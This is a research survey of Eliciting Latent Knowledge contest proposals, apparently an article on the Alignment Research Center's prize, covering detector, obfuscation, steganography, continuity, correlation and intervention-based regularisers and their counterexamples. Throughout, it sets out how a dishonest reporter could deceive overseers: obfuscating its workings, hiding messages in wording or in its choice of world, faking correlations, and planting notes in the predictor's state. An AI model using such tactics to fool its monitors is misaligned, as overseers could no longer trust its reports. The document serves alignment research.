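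A more powerful detector may not solve the problem, because the translator's activations also contain information about the scene. A powerful enough detector could use that information to work out what viewers would believe, building its own model of human reasoning in the process. It would then penalise honest and dishonest reporters alike. The detector is useful only if it is strong enough to unscramble a simulator but too weak to learn to predict humans itself. The Alignment Research Center argues that there may be no such detector, because undoing the obfuscation can be much more complex than learning to predict people from scratch.

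The same argument defeats the penalty on short edits. An obfuscated version of the memorising reporter still outputs nonsense when paired with the wrong predictor, but nobody can find the check for the predictor and delete it. Adapting the reporter is as hard as writing a new simulator, so its shortest useful edit is 20 units, the same as the translator's.

One commenter on the contest results suggested blinding the predictor instead of the reporter. The commenter argued that even if an obfuscated human simulator got through, it would predict rather poorly, so developers would know that the predictor was not relying on one. But a predictor has to foresee what thieves and guards will do, and may predict poorly without a model of people. ARC wanted methods that do not change the predictor's training, because developers would otherwise have a reason to prefer an unrestricted predictor.

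### Whether obfuscation is affordable

As an extreme example, the Alignment Research Center cited indistinguishability obfuscation, a proposed cryptographic technique for rewriting programs. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no feasible computation can tell their rewritten versions apart. The Center said that many people considered the technique plausible, and that it would make a reporter impossible to adapt to almost any purpose except by asking it questions and using the answers. It also said that simpler forms of obfuscation would defeat each of the concrete entries.

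P, the anonymous prizewinner, challenged the claim that an obfuscated simulator would still be simpler and faster than a translator. P argued that this kind of obfuscation seems to need enormous computation, and quoted estimates from Wikipedia and from a paper on one construction.

| Program to obfuscate | Time to produce | Storage or memory | Time to run once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether 32 bits are all 1 | 23.5 minutes | 11.6 gigabytes | 77 milliseconds |
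| The AES encryption standard | Not given | 18 petabytes | About 272 years |
| Multiply two 2-bit numbers | 10^27 years | 20 zettabytes | 130 million years |

The last program only multiplies numbers between 0 and 3. The time needed to construct it grows exponentially with the size of the program, and P could not find a better method. P doubted that anybody could improve the technique enough to make an obfuscated simulator hard to distinguish from a simple direct translator.

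Cryptographers also regarded indistinguishability obfuscation as far from practical. Bruce Schneier (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, wrote that pretty simple calculations took days of computing, and he expected no real-world use unless the technique improved by many orders of magnitude. But fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, had also begun as an impractical theoretical result and had come close to being useful after decades of work. Schneier thought obfuscation might progress similarly over 20 or 30 years.

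Paul Christiano replied to P that the size of the computational overhead does not matter for the counterexample. He argued that if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible at all, it multiplies the computation a program needs by a constant that depends only on the level of security. A constant factor closes only a fixed part of the gap between simulation and translation, and the nine features listed by the Alignment Research Center allow the breaker to make that gap arbitrarily large.

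In the earlier illustration of computation time, the simulator was faster than the translator once the predictor had more than a billion variables. If obfuscation multiplies the simulator's computation time by k, that threshold rises to k billion. With 10 trillion variables, the simulator is still faster if k is below 10,000. An ordinary processor checks 32 bits in roughly a billionth of a second, so the first row of the table implies a k of about 77 million, and the predictor would need about 77 quadrillion variables for this reply to work. The other rows would require vastly more.

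Under the contest's rules, P's objection fails even if the overhead is exponential. The exponent depends on the size of the human simulator, which stays the same as the predictor grows, so the overhead is a fixed number that a large enough predictor exceeds. P's figures matter more outside the rules, because no physical predictor can have an unlimited number of variables, and a breaker who needed the full cryptographic technique would have to imagine a predictor far larger than any that developers could build.

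Christiano, however, thought it relatively optimistic to assume the breaker would need the full technique. It is already hard to tell what a neural network is doing from its parameters, and he expected this to get harder quickly if training specifically rewarded the network for being incomprehensible. He valued the cryptographic result mainly as an indication of whether the obfuscator or the interpreter wins in the limit.

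P conceded that the counterexample was good enough for the contest, given the uncertainty, but still expected the interpreter to win in practice. P suggested that Christiano's intuition came from networks being incomprehensible to *humans*. A network's activations take the form they do because training optimises them for the rest of the network to process. If one network can write a value and read it back, another should be able to learn to read it, since the same kind of training shapes both. Only complex cryptography could prevent this, and even that might not if obfuscated programs turn out to be exponentially large.

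Christiano agreed with much of this. He also believed that gradient descent could learn to use the activations of an obfuscated reporter, and said that he often relied on the assumption that gradient descent cannot hide something from itself. But the entries also need the step from an obfuscated simulator to a usable model of the human to be simpler than the step from a direct translator to one. If unscrambling the simulator takes 15 units and writing a new one takes 20, a penalty can still distinguish the two reporters. If unscrambling takes 25, another network might well learn to do it, but the penalty would be the same for both reporters.

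## Rewarding answers that carry information about the world

Obfuscation can disguise how a human simulator works, but it doesn't change the simulator's answers, which depend only on the predicted video. Many entrants therefore proposed rewarding answers that carry information about the predictor's state beyond what the video shows.

### Answers that vary with the state

The Alignment Research Center starts with two scenes that look identical on camera. In one, the diamond is on its pedestal. In the other, somebody has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. Only the direct translator gives different answers in the two scenes.

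A regulariser could reward this difference by measuring how hard a reporter's answers are to predict, or how much they change when the predictor's state changes. If A is the answer, a reward for unpredictability is

loss = answer loss − λ × H(A | video)

where H(A | video) is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, that remains after watching the video.

In the earlier set of 1,000 scenes, 600 videos show a diamond, and 100 of those are fakes. Someone who watches one of the 600 still has 0.65 bits of uncertainty about the translator's answer. The other 400 videos show an empty pedestal and leave no uncertainty, so the translator's average reward is 0.39 bits. The simulator's reward is zero because the video fully determines its answers.

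But unpredictable answers need not be true. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed, the arbitrary number from which a program generates its random choices. This reporter infers from the video, as a human would, the probability of each world that could have produced it. It then uses irrelevant digits of the state to pick one of those worlds according to these probabilities, and answers as if that world were real.

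Suppose people know that one in six videos showing a diamond is fake, but cannot tell which. The random-seed reporter answers that the diamond is gone in about 100 of the 600 scenes, and scores the same 0.39 bits as the translator. It chooses those scenes independently of what happened, so on average it catches only 17 of the 100 fakes and wrongly reports 83 real diamonds as gone.

Labelled questions do not expose this reporter, because people label a scene only when they are confident, and the answer is then the same in nearly every world they find plausible. Rewarding sensitivity does not expose it either, because a small change in the digits that form the seed can change which world the reporter chooses, while the translator's answer changes only if the diamond is affected.

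Picking a world at random adds little to the work of simulating a human, so if simulation is much simpler and faster than translation, the random-seed reporter is too. The Alignment Research Center had already listed this counterexample, so the best entries of this type received an honorable mention.

### Answers that help a second AI

Honest answers are useful in a way that random ones are not, because they convey information in a simple form. The largest family of prize-winning proposals tried to reward this usefulness. Entrants proposed training a second model, a helper, to perform some task using the reporter's answers, and lowering the reporter's loss when the helper did well.

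In the most common version, the helper guesses the predictor's activations. In others, it predicts future video or acts in the physical world, for example by tampering with sensors or defending them. The helper might receive only a few answers, or it might question the reporter freely until it has a nearly complete picture of the scene in human terms.

The proposal is most plausible if the helper has limited computation. Let z be the predictor's state. The reporter computes its answer A from z, so the answer reduces an ideal helper's uncertainty about z by

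H(z | video) − H(z | video, A) = H(A | video)

This is the same quantity as in the reward for unpredictability. Every bit of information about z is equally useful to a helper with unlimited computation, so the random-seed reporter again does as well as the translator.

A weaker helper can tell the two reporters apart. Suppose the values of 300 activations depend only on whether the diamond is real, and the helper has to guess each one separately. After seeing a video of a diamond, the helper has 0.65 bits of uncertainty about each activation, or 195 bits in total. The translator's answer removes all of it. The random-seed reporter's answer depends on a scrambled combination of unrelated digits, so it gives the helper no information about the 300 activations.

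The limit can also be too strict. To use an honest answer such as "the diamond is gone", the helper has to convert it into the predictor's terms. This is direct translation in reverse, and may also take a lot of computation.

Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar proposed a design in which one part of the system has to predict the second half of the video by asking the reporter questions. Predicting some training scenes well requires a superhuman understanding of the room, so the predictions would be worse if the reporter passed on only what a person would believe.

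They acknowledged that a system restricted to human concepts might predict less accurately than an unrestricted one, but hoped that a high-level summary would often be enough. They also saw that the questions might be useless for eliciting knowledge, for example if the system just asked what the input was, and that the reporter might hide information in its answers.

### Messages hidden in the answers

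Hiding information in ordinary-looking answers is called steganography. The reporter and the helper train together, so training can reward any code that they both learn. The simplest code is the choice of wording. If the reporter has 1,024 ways to say that the diamond is safe, its choice carries ten bits, while an honest yes or no carries at most one. The helper needs only a lookup table to decode the message, so limiting its computation does not prevent steganography.

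Even if the reporter can answer only yes or no, there are still questions that people cannot settle, so no label contradicts a false answer to them. Suppose there are 20 such questions, and the true answer to each is independently "yes" nine times out of ten. The true answers carry 9.4 bits in total, but a reporter that ignores the truth and uses each answer as one binary digit of a message can send 20 bits. Honest answers could carry as much only if they were as unpredictable as coin tosses.

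The Alignment Research Center regards both channels as essentially always available, which is why the entries they defeated received only honorable mentions.

Other entrants tried to close both channels. Some removed everything from an answer except its meaning, or asked only questions with few possible answers. Some also required the answers to be consistent with one another. For example, if a reporter answers that a thief has entered and nobody has left, it must also answer that somebody is in the room. The reporter then has to fit its message into a description of one believable scene, which may take far more computation than choosing 20 separate digits.

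Krakovna, Varma and Kumar suggested penalising long or unpredictable answers, and training another network to detect questions and answers that did not look human. A reader doubted that there was a simple way to prevent steganography, or hidden messages, in such systems. The reply was that penalising unpredictability would not solve the general problem, but would discourage needless variation, provided that hidden messages made answers less predictable than true answers would be. This penalty is the opposite of the earlier reward for unpredictability. On its own it would favour the human simulator, so the incentive for honesty has to come entirely from the usefulness of the answers.

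Two other participants proposed using more models to disrupt the codes. One pointed out that separately trained models would probably invent different codes, and asked whether training could remove any information their answers did not share, for instance by having the models read one another's notes. However, this participant expected the models to converge on a shared code eventually. The other proposed passing answers along a randomly ordered row of reporters, as in the game of telephone, and discarding any reporter that stopped using human concepts, but recognised that a code within ordinary language might survive.

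### Messages in the choice of world

A reporter can pass consistency checks by describing a single world that a person finds plausible, as the random-seed reporter does. The harder counterexample is a reporter that picks this world in a way the helper can decode.

A dishonest reporter can do this by running the code from the earlier compression example in reverse. It takes digits that describe the predictor's state and gives the answers those digits represent, rather than converting answers into digits.

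| Next digits of the message | Is the diamond on the pedestal? | Has anyone entered? | How often these answers occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | No | 1/2 |
| 10 | Yes | Yes | 1/4 |
| 110 | No | Yes | 1/8 |
| 111 | No | No | 1/8 |

If the message is a random string of zeros and ones, each pair of answers occurs exactly as often as a person would expect. The helper uses the same table to recover the digits, an average of 1.75 per scene. Whether the reporter announces a theft therefore depends on the message, not on the diamond. The message could even encode the fact that the diamond is gone, in a form only the helper can read.

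The labelled data would not reveal the code. When a person is almost certain of an answer, the code maps nearly every possible message to that answer, so the reporter almost always agrees with the label.

With hundreds of related questions, the reporter would need arithmetic coding or a similar shortcut instead of a table, and the helper would have to reverse the process within its own limits. The Alignment Research Center accepts that this may be infeasible in general but can imagine worlds where it is possible.

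The simplest case is a question about something unconnected with everything else, such as events on the dark side of the moon, where the reporter can make up details without contradicting its other answers. Developers could avoid such questions, but tampering gives the reporter similar freedom in questions about the vault. If a person thinks that someone may have tampered with the camera, the video leaves many details of the scene open. The reporter can even use its answer about whether any tampering took place to send information.

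This argument depends on the further assumption that such an efficient code exists, so entries that only this argument could defeat won prizes. One entrant, who won $10,000, thought his proposal probably survived even this counterexample, but was not sure it was promising in practice.

### Generating the state from an answer

P, the anonymous prizewinner, proposed a related method and denied that the steganography objection applied to it. People supply all the answers during training, so no reporter could encode a message in them.

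The method trains a generator on labelled scenes. For each scene, the generator receives a question Q and the human answer A, and learns how probable each possible predictor state z is. To answer a new question, the system uses Bayes' rule,

P(A|Q,z) ∝ P(A|Q) × P(z|Q,A)

and picks the answer with the highest value. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(A|Q) is the probability of the answer before looking at the state, which the system learns from the labelled data, and P(z|Q,A) comes from the generator.

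Suppose that "safe" is the right answer in nine scenes out of ten and "gone" in the tenth, but the generator gives the actual state 1,000 times as much probability under "gone" as under "safe". Multiplying each answer's base rate by the generator's factor gives a ratio of 0.1 × 1,000 to 0.9 × 1, so "gone" is about 111 times as probable. P expected the generator's factor to outweigh the base rate in this way, since even a mediocre image generator is very unlikely to produce a cat when asked for a dog. Checking every possible answer might be slow, but developers could train a faster reporter to reproduce the results.

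P also argued that training would favour an honest generator, which turns the answer "the diamond is there" directly into the predictor's representation of a diamond. A dishonest generator first has to compute which worlds would lead a person to give that answer, including worlds with a screen in front of the camera. Both have to generate the whole state, so simulating the human adds a step without avoiding the work of translation.

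Paul Christiano first suggested that a generator could run the human's model to imagine a scene that fitted the answer, then fill in the remaining activations at random. P replied that this would give a terrible loss, because the generator has to predict all the activations. Christiano asked what kind of generator P had in mind. He thought a generator that produced the activations in sequence, each based on the earlier ones, would mostly learn a copy of the predictor. P agreed that this was a bad choice and specified a conditional variational autoencoder, a version of the model described earlier that also receives the question and answer. A penalty on the squared parameters of the part that produces the state would keep that part simple.

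Christiano realised he had been looking at a different submission by P. He agreed that the autoencoder was the most promising version, and that for the moment the approach seemed more promising than the methods that steganography could defeat. But he worried that one answer gives very little information about the state. If the state takes a million bits to describe, the answer to a yes-or-no question can shorten the description by at most one bit. Training might then favour a simpler generator that ignores the answer.

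He also sketched a new counterexample, which resembles the one in which people's belief is settled before the truth:

1. The generator assumes that the scene comes from the training data and that a person gave the stated answer. It therefore considers undetected tampering very unlikely, but not impossible.
2. It fills in the state in an order that depends on the scene. Sometimes it fills in the tampering before it fills in what happened to the diamond.
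3. If the state contains undetected tampering, the likeliest explanation is that the person was wrong, so the generator stops relying on the answer to predict where the diamond is.

Suppose a thief fakes the video and takes the diamond. Once the generator reaches step 3, it assigns the missing diamond the same probability whether the person answered "safe" or "gone". But a video showing a diamond is more likely if the person answered "safe". If it is 50 times more likely and nothing else distinguishes the answers, Bayes' rule selects "safe", the answer a human simulator would give.

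Christiano acknowledged that this was not yet a formal counterexample and that the entry seemed somewhat harder to defeat than the penalty on late variables. P asked for pseudocode and answered that the generator would gain nothing from step 3 in size or accuracy, because people are always right in the training data. Step 3 could even reduce accuracy in training scenes where someone tampers with the camera but leaves the diamond alone, since the answer "safe" is true there. P later withdrew this reply, and the exchange ended without a formal counterexample.

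Other participants questioned whether the generator would connect an answer to the right part of the state. A commenter called interstice expected the generator to associate "safe" with both a diamond in the room and a diamond on camera, and asked which would matter more if they conflicted. P replied that an AI searching for plans with the answer "yes" would then preserve both the diamond and its image, which would not be a terrible failure. P's reply holds only if the search prefers plans where all the evidence agrees. If the search accepts any plan where "yes" is more probable than "no", a convincing image that affects many activations could outweigh the evidence of a theft.

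Thomas, another entrant, suggested that several parts of the state might correlate with the diamond, so training could rely on any of them. P answered that a generator cannot pick one and ignore the others, because it has to produce them all. Thomas also worried about circumstances missing from the training data, such as an action that turns off the lights and disables some of the sensors. The generator might then assign the state a very low probability given *any* answer. Thomas argued that rejecting every such case would be safe but would defeat the purpose of having a powerful predictor.

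### Usefulness to a person or to the predictor

Rewarding answers that help a *person* predict future video can favour false answers. Suppose a thief has replaced the diamond with a perfect picture of it. A person who is told that the diamond is gone will expect the camera to show an empty pedestal, but one who is told that it is safe will correctly expect to see a diamond. The human simulator's answers can therefore help more with prediction than true answers do. Penalising their extra computation fails in the same way as the penalty on late variables.

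Other prize-winning entries made the answers useful to the predictor. The predictor would run for a while, the reporter would translate the predictor's state into human terms, and another AI would reason about this description using the human's model, perhaps better than a person could. The reporter would then translate the conclusions back for the predictor to use in finishing its forecast. A direct translator might save the predictor some computation, but a human simulator would save none, because the predictor would already have had to do the human-style reasoning to produce the description.

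The Alignment Research Center objects that the reporter may have better ways to exploit the other AI than giving it an honest description. If the predictor needs the result of a long calculation, the reporter could describe a room where a computer is running that calculation and the output determines what happens next. The other AI might then spend most of its time working out the output. If the reporter could choose any calculation, and the other AI spent nearly all its effort on it, this would be close to the best possible use of that AI, even though the described room would have almost nothing in common with the real one.

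## Checking answers against one another

A dishonest reporter can describe one scene convincingly and still contradict its answers about others. Entrants who rewarded useful answers also required the answers about a single scene to be consistent, which left a reporter less room for hidden messages. Three other regularisers compare answers across scenes. Sam Marks proposed comparing scenes where the world is almost the same, and Christiano and colleagues suggested looking for suspicious patterns over many scenes. Abram Demski proposed changing a fact inside the predictor and checking whether the reporter's other answers change to match.

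### Small changes in the world

Marks's premise is that an honest reporter's answers should change only a little when the world changes only a little.

The Alignment Research Center explains the idea with a robber who puts a screen in front of the camera and then steals the diamond. The screen shows a film of the room with the diamond in it. Over successive attempts, the screen goes up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. The camera catches the screen on its way up in the first nine attempts, but in the tenth the screen goes up entirely between two frames. A camera that took 300 frames a second would give this result, since the screen takes 1/256 of a second to go up in the ninth attempt and 1/512 in the tenth.

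| Attempt | What the camera records | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A screen going up | Diamond gone | Diamond gone |
| Ninth | One frame with the screen partly raised | Diamond gone | Diamond gone |
| Tenth | Nothing unusual | Diamond gone | Diamond safe |

The world hardly changes between the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator's answer flips. The Center explains that the simulator has to work backwards from the video to the state of the world that produced it, and the inverse of a continuous function can jump. For example, a runner's position on a circular track changes smoothly with the distance run. Someone who sees only the position, and knows that the runner has not finished a lap, will infer that the runner has covered almost no distance when just past the starting line, and almost a whole lap when just short of it.

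A regulariser can penalise such jumps:

penalty = average difference between the answers for z and z′

The penalty is averaged over pairs of nearby predictor states, z and z′. It best suits questions about positions and orientations, because people expect those answers to vary smoothly. For example, when asked how far the diamond is from its pedestal a minute after the screen goes up, the translator might answer 20 metres for the ninth attempt and 20.1 for the tenth, while the simulator answers 20 and then zero. The calculation needs no labels, so a developer can apply it to scenes that would fool anybody.

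The intuition appeared earlier in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016), which describes a system that learns to put food in a room. It trains on camera and scale readings that people label as food or not food. An object that looks and weighs the same as a sandwich would fool the camera, the scale and any people watching, and nothing in the training examples rules it out. According to Paul Christiano, the paper expressed hope that some assumption about continuity would make it possible to recognise such a state from the states leading up to it, but he did not think this would work.

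### How to measure a small change

The simplest measure of change is the distance between two sets of activations. The Alignment Research Center objects that this distance may have little to do with how much the world has changed. In its counterexample, the predictor describes the world with a set of sentences. Adding "not" to "the diamond is on the pedestal" changes one word among perhaps ten thousand, so the two states are very close, yet they describe opposite situations. If a fake picture keeps the video the same, the human simulator gives the same answer for both states and is not penalised. The direct translator correctly changes its answer, so training penalises it.

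A developer might instead train the predictor to represent the world more smoothly, so that the predicted video, or the next moment's state, changes continuously with the present state. It is unclear whether such a representation always exists. Even if it does, a small change in the present state can make a large difference later. The Center's example is a ball whose position after a few seconds changes abruptly as its initial momentum varies. A ball that needs a speed of 3 metres per second to get over a hump will roll back at 2.99 and continue down the far side at 3.01. An honest reporter has to give very different answers about where the ball ends up in these two cases.

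Smooth changes from one moment to the next do not prevent this. If the gap between two possible worlds doubles every tenth of a second, it grows from one nanometre to about a metre in three seconds.

The robber's screen could have the same effect on the direct translator if the vault locked its doors whenever a camera frame showed a screen going up. The ninth attempt would then fail and the tenth would succeed, so the direct translator's answer would change from "safe" to "gone". People watching the ninth video would see the doors lock, and people watching the tenth would see nothing wrong, so the human simulator would answer "safe" both times. The penalty would favour the simulator in a scene almost identical to the one that motivated the penalty.

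One reader of the ARC report had proposed measuring the distance between a state in the predictor's model and a state in the human's by comparing predictions instead of activations. An imagined opponent chooses actions to make the two models' forecasts diverge as much as possible, and the distance is large if the opponent succeeds. Christiano asked what would happen if the AI had connected the camera and the vault's controls to a box that simulated the human's model. People's forecasts would then keep coming true, so the distance between this state and a safe one would be zero. A continuity penalty based on this measure would push a reporter to answer "safe" in both.

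The reader replied that a predictor would allow for somebody removing the box, which would distinguish the two states unless another AI guarded the box. Christiano agreed that tampering that could never leave a sign was fairly unrealistic. But he worried that almost every state might be only a few actions away from something the human's model could not explain, in which case the measure would give little guidance.

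The Alignment Research Center had neither received nor found a definition of continuity under which the direct translator is reliably smoother than the human simulator.

### Correlations that expose a simulator

Christiano and colleagues run one predictor on many inputs and check whether the reporter's answers form a pattern that a person would find believable. They do not require neighbouring scenes to have similar answers. In the simplest case, two scenes have nearly the same actions and videos, but only one shows obvious tampering. If the reporter's answers indicate tampering only in that scene, they may be describing what people can detect.

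A subtler check uses correlations. Suppose a robber will take the diamond unless the vault's AI prevents it. Over some range of scenes, the AI stops the robber 1% of the time, and 1% of the time it tampers with the sensors so that nothing appears to have happened. Some of the AI's plans have a feature X, such as reading one location in the computer's memory over and over. This looks harmless but can corrupt neighbouring locations, and it is the first step towards taking over the camera.

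The predictor represents this mechanism, so when X is present it assigns tampering a probability of 49%. A person can notice X but does not know what it does, and still assigns tampering 1%. Both assign a 1% chance to the diamond being truly safe. The diamond will *look* safe on video if the AI has either stopped the robber or tampered, so in scenes with X the predictor gives this a probability of about 50%, while the person gives it about 2%.

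The human simulator takes its videos from the predictor and its explanations from the person. In half of the scenes with X it finds a video of a safe diamond. The person considers the two explanations equally likely, so the simulator gives each of them about half of the probability:

reported chance of tampering = 50% × 50% = 25%

reported chance of real safety = 50% × 50% = 25%

Before seeing the video, a person who considers the two events independent gives a probability of 1% × 1% = 0.01% to both being true, and 1% + 1% − 0.01% = 1.99% to a safe-looking video. After seeing such a video, the person puts the probability that both are true at 0.01 / 1.99, or about 0.5%. Only half of the scenes with X have such a video, so the simulator's overall figure is about 0.25%. Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% alongside the two figures of 25%, but that number seems to apply only to scenes in which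 the diamond looks safe.

If the simulator's two answers were unrelated, both would be true in about 6% of the scenes (25% × 25%). The difference between 6% and 0.25% is easy to detect with 1,000 scenes that have feature X.

| In 1,000 scenes with X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 490 | About 250 |
| Diamond really safe | 10 | About 250 |
| Both | About 5 | 2 or 3 |
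| Both, if the two were unrelated | About 5 | About 62 |
| Correlation | 0 | −0.32 |

The simulator's answers exclude each other because either explanation is enough to account for the video. A person who thinks tampering explains the video has no reason to suppose that the AI also stopped the robber. This is normal reasoning about a single video, but over many scenes it produces a correlation between the answers that nothing in the vault causes.

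A short derivation shows when the correlation appears. Suppose a person considers tampering and real safety independent, with probabilities a and b, and the predictor expects a safe-looking video r times as often as the person does. The simulator then reports the events with probabilities ra and rb, and the combination with probability rab. The combination therefore differs from what unrelated events would give by

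rab − (ra × rb) = r(1 − r)ab

In the example r is about 25, so the correlation is negative. If the person expects safe-looking videos too often, r is below 1 and the simulator's answers are positively correlated instead. If r equals 1, there is no correlation. The check can therefore catch a simulator only where people are wrong about how often they will see something, and a developer must know the direction of people's mistake to know which correlation to penalise.

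Tampering and real safety might not be independent. If they never happened together, the translator would also report a negative correlation, about −0.10 with these numbers. Christiano and colleagues write that the simulator's negative correlation will be stronger whenever r is above 1. This seems slightly too strong a claim. If the true chances were 25% each and the two never happened together, the translator's correlation would be −0.33, marginally stronger than the simulator's −0.32.

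### Turning the pattern into a penalty

In simplified form, the regulariser is:

```
counts = 0 for every combination of answers
repeat many times:
    state = predictor's state for a sampled scene and action
    combination = reporter's answers about that state
    counts[combination] += 1
distribution = counts divided by their total
penalty = how implausible a person finds the distribution
```

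For the tampering example, the combination consists of four yes-or-no answers: whether X is present, whether there was tampering, whether the diamond is safe, and whether it looks safe. The check needs only the frequencies of the 16 possible combinations. From these, a developer can calculate how often the diamond looks safe when X is present, and compare that with the person's 2% to learn the direction of the mistake. Randomly chosen properties would seldom produce a useful test, so Christiano and colleagues suggest searching for the tests that a reporter is most likely to fail.

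Checking a reporter's answers against one another was meant to make dishonesty require more computation. The ordinary human simulator treats each scene separately and gives the answer people would find most convincing for that scene. To look consistent across scenes, it may have to take into account many other inputs the developer could have tested it on, because it has no information about which ones the developer chose.

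Christiano and colleagues compare checking a reporter's answers against one another to a result in complexity theory about a weak verifier that questions powerful provers. A single prover can work out the most convincing answers with a moderate amount of memory, so the verifier learns only what it could have checked itself with that much memory. Two provers who cannot hear each other's questions need a set of answers that stays convincing for every pair of questions, and in general they cannot find one even in exponential time. Copies of a reporter that each see one scene are in a similar position, so honesty might be the easiest way to keep their answers consistent.

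### Faking the correlations

Christiano and colleagues nevertheless suspect that some way of cheating always exists. If none did, consistency alone would determine the truth, whereas people usually have to choose between several consistent stories and prefer the simple ones that have worked before. For the correlation check, they sketch a reporter that works as follows:

1. It begins with the human simulator's probabilities for the scene.
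2. It searches for a property X of the scene, and two other properties, Y and Z, that an ordinary simulator would correlate suspiciously whenever X is present.
3. It works out whether the suspicious correlation would be positive or negative.
4. It shifts its answers about Y and Z in the opposite direction, while keeping them compatible with the video.
5. It repeats this for enough sets of properties that the lower penalty outweighs the loss of plausibility in individual scenes.

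In the tampering example, the required shift is modest. The ordinary simulator reports both tampering and real safety in about 0.5% of the scenes with X in which the diamond looks safe. If a reporter instead reports both in 17% of those scenes, and splits the rest equally between tampering alone and real safety alone, it reports each event in about 29% of all scenes with X and both in about 8.6%. Since 29% of 29% is about 8.6%, the two reports are no longer correlated.

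The reporter is no more honest than before. In safe-looking scenes with X, the diamond is gone about 98% of the time, yet the reporter answers that it is safe 59% of the time. People are too unsure about such scenes to label them, so no label contradicts these answers.

If the reporter gave the double explanation more often, the correlation would become positive. A penalty that kept falling as the correlation rose would then rank this reporter above the direct translator. Ideally the translator would have the lowest possible penalty, but Christiano and colleagues thought this was hard to arrange, because the human's model contains real errors and honest answers will sometimes look strange when judged by it. They had very little idea whether this problem would be fatal.

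Most of the cheating depends only on the human's model, so the computation it needs does not grow with the predictor. The exception is step 3, in which the reporter must find out whether people see reassuring videos more or less often than they expect. To do this, it would apparently have to run the whole predictor on several scenes that have feature X, which could take far more computation than translation.

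An intermediate model would avoid that computation. Christiano and colleagues suppose that the human's Bayes net has size N, the intermediate model 2N and the predictor a trillion times N. If the intermediate model predicts better than people do, the errors it finds in their model are probably real. It also only needs to get the direction of each error right. If it raised the chance of tampering given X from 1% to just 5%, it would still correctly show that people underestimate how often the diamond will look safe.

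Suppose, as in earlier illustrations, that translation uses a thousandth of the predictor, and so takes a billion N of computation. A million runs of the intermediate model take two million N, 500 times less. Running the full predictor once would take a thousand times more than translation.

Christiano and colleagues describe this argument as very far from conclusive. To be sure that the cheating works, someone would have to specify the checks and the cheating procedure precisely and confirm that the result has a low loss. They think it quite possible that some other consistency check would give direct translation a large computational advantage.

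### Changing one answer and rerunning the predictor

The correlation check only observes a reporter's answers. Demski's proposal is closer to an experiment. The developer alters the predictor's state so that one answer changes, and then examines the others. As the Alignment Research Center describes it, a training step goes like this:

1. A person questions the reporter about a sampled scene.
2. The person, or a random procedure, picks a question Q and an answer A that the reporter did not give.
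3. The developer makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that leads the reporter to answer A.
4. The predictor recomputes every variable that depends on the changed ones.
5. The reporter answers other questions about the new state, and a person judges whether the answers make sense.

Suppose the diamond stays on its pedestal all day, and the person asks for a state in which it is gone at noon. With a direct translator, the smallest change alters the variables that represent the diamond at noon. When the predictor reruns, the later frames show an empty pedestal and an alarm goes off. The translator's other answers describe these consequences.

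An ordinary human simulator reads only the video, so the smallest change is to edit just enough frames to persuade a viewer that the diamond is gone at noon. The video comes last in the computation, so no later steps remain to be rerun after the edit. The frames from one o'clock therefore still show the diamond, and the reporter describes a diamond that vanishes and comes back for no reason.

Demski explains the reasoning behind the proposal in *ELK Thought Dump* (2022). He had long thought that a belief corresponds to reality if changing one would have the same consequences as changing the other. For example, changing the air pressure at one point in a computer model of a hurricane has effects that resemble those of the same change in the real storm. If every model worked this way, a developer could find where a predictor represents a hurricane by looking for the part of its computation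 that responds to changes as people expect a hurricane to.

People may be wrong about causes that a strong predictor models correctly. Demski suggests averaging the penalty for a mismatch over the causal theories that people consider possible, weighted by their probabilities. For example, people might give three theories probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%. If the penalty for a full mismatch is 1, a reporter whose answers fit only the first theory has an average penalty of 0.3, while one whose answers fit only the third has an average penalty of 0.95. The third theory could still be true, so the penalty is evidence about a reporter's quality but doesn't prove that it is dishonest.

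### A theft that only the tester knows about

A human simulator that contained a detailed understanding of the predictor could make the same changes as a translator. A later writer who reorganised Demski's notes explains how the test might catch this simulator too. The person asks for a state in which somebody has stolen the diamond but the video is unchanged. The developer then resets the reporter, which removes any memory of the change, and presents the new state as an ordinary scene. A reporter that works out what viewers would believe answers that the diamond is safe, which the person who asked for the theft knows is false.

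Having a person operate the vault and label the results gave the same advantage, but only for attacks a person could understand. In Demski's test, the person only has to name the outcome, so nobody needs to understand how the theft works.

The test works only if the reporter has no sign that anything has changed. *ELK Thought Dump* explicitly requires the reporter to answer each question by examining the predictor, without any information about the other questions or earlier changes.

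One reader of the later post asked whether a developer could change only the predictor's inputs, rather than editing its internal state directly. The post's writer saw no particular reason why this would fail. Every change to the inputs also changes the state, but some states do not correspond to any input, so changing only the inputs might require larger changes.

### Reporters without a fixed place to look

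The third step in the procedure is much easier if each answer depends on a fixed set of variables, because the developer then knows which ones to alter. The Alignment Research Center doubts that this holds in general. In the earlier example of a predictor that keeps an unordered list of claims, the claim about the diamond can be anywhere in the list, and other claims may repeat it or follow from it. If 40 claims out of 1,000 imply that the diamond is on its pedestal, changing one of them leaves 39 that contradict the changed claim.

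A related difficulty comes from Demski's own analysis. Many predictors reason from effects back to causes as well as simulating events in the order they happen. Demski points out that their computation then no longer matches the world in a simple way. Suppose a predictor computes that an alarm rings, infers that a diamond was stolen, and stores both facts. If a developer switches off the alarm in the predictor's state and reruns everything computed from it, the theft disappears as well. The direct translator then reports that silencing the alarm has returned the diamond to its pedestal. A person would find this absurd and penalise the direct translator, even though it reported honestly.

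For this reason, Demski wanted the reporter itself to modify the predictor so that the predictor reasons as if the change had happened in the world. This would avoid the mistake about the alarm, but it lets the reporter control what goes into the new state.

### Instructions written into the state

Demski saw that a dishonest reporter could ignore most of the predictor and use that control to keep notes in one section of it. When a person requests a change, the reporter writes the request there. When questions arrive later, it reads the note and gives the answers a person would give if told about the change. Resetting the reporter doesn't help, because the note is in the predictor.

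The Alignment Research Center shows that the same failure can occur even if the reporter does not choose the change. In its version, the reporter checks a fixed part of the predictor's state, called the signal, before every answer. If the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human watching the video. If the signal looks altered, it treats the alteration as a code for some imagined change to the scene, and simulates a human who watches the video and answers questions about the scene with that change.

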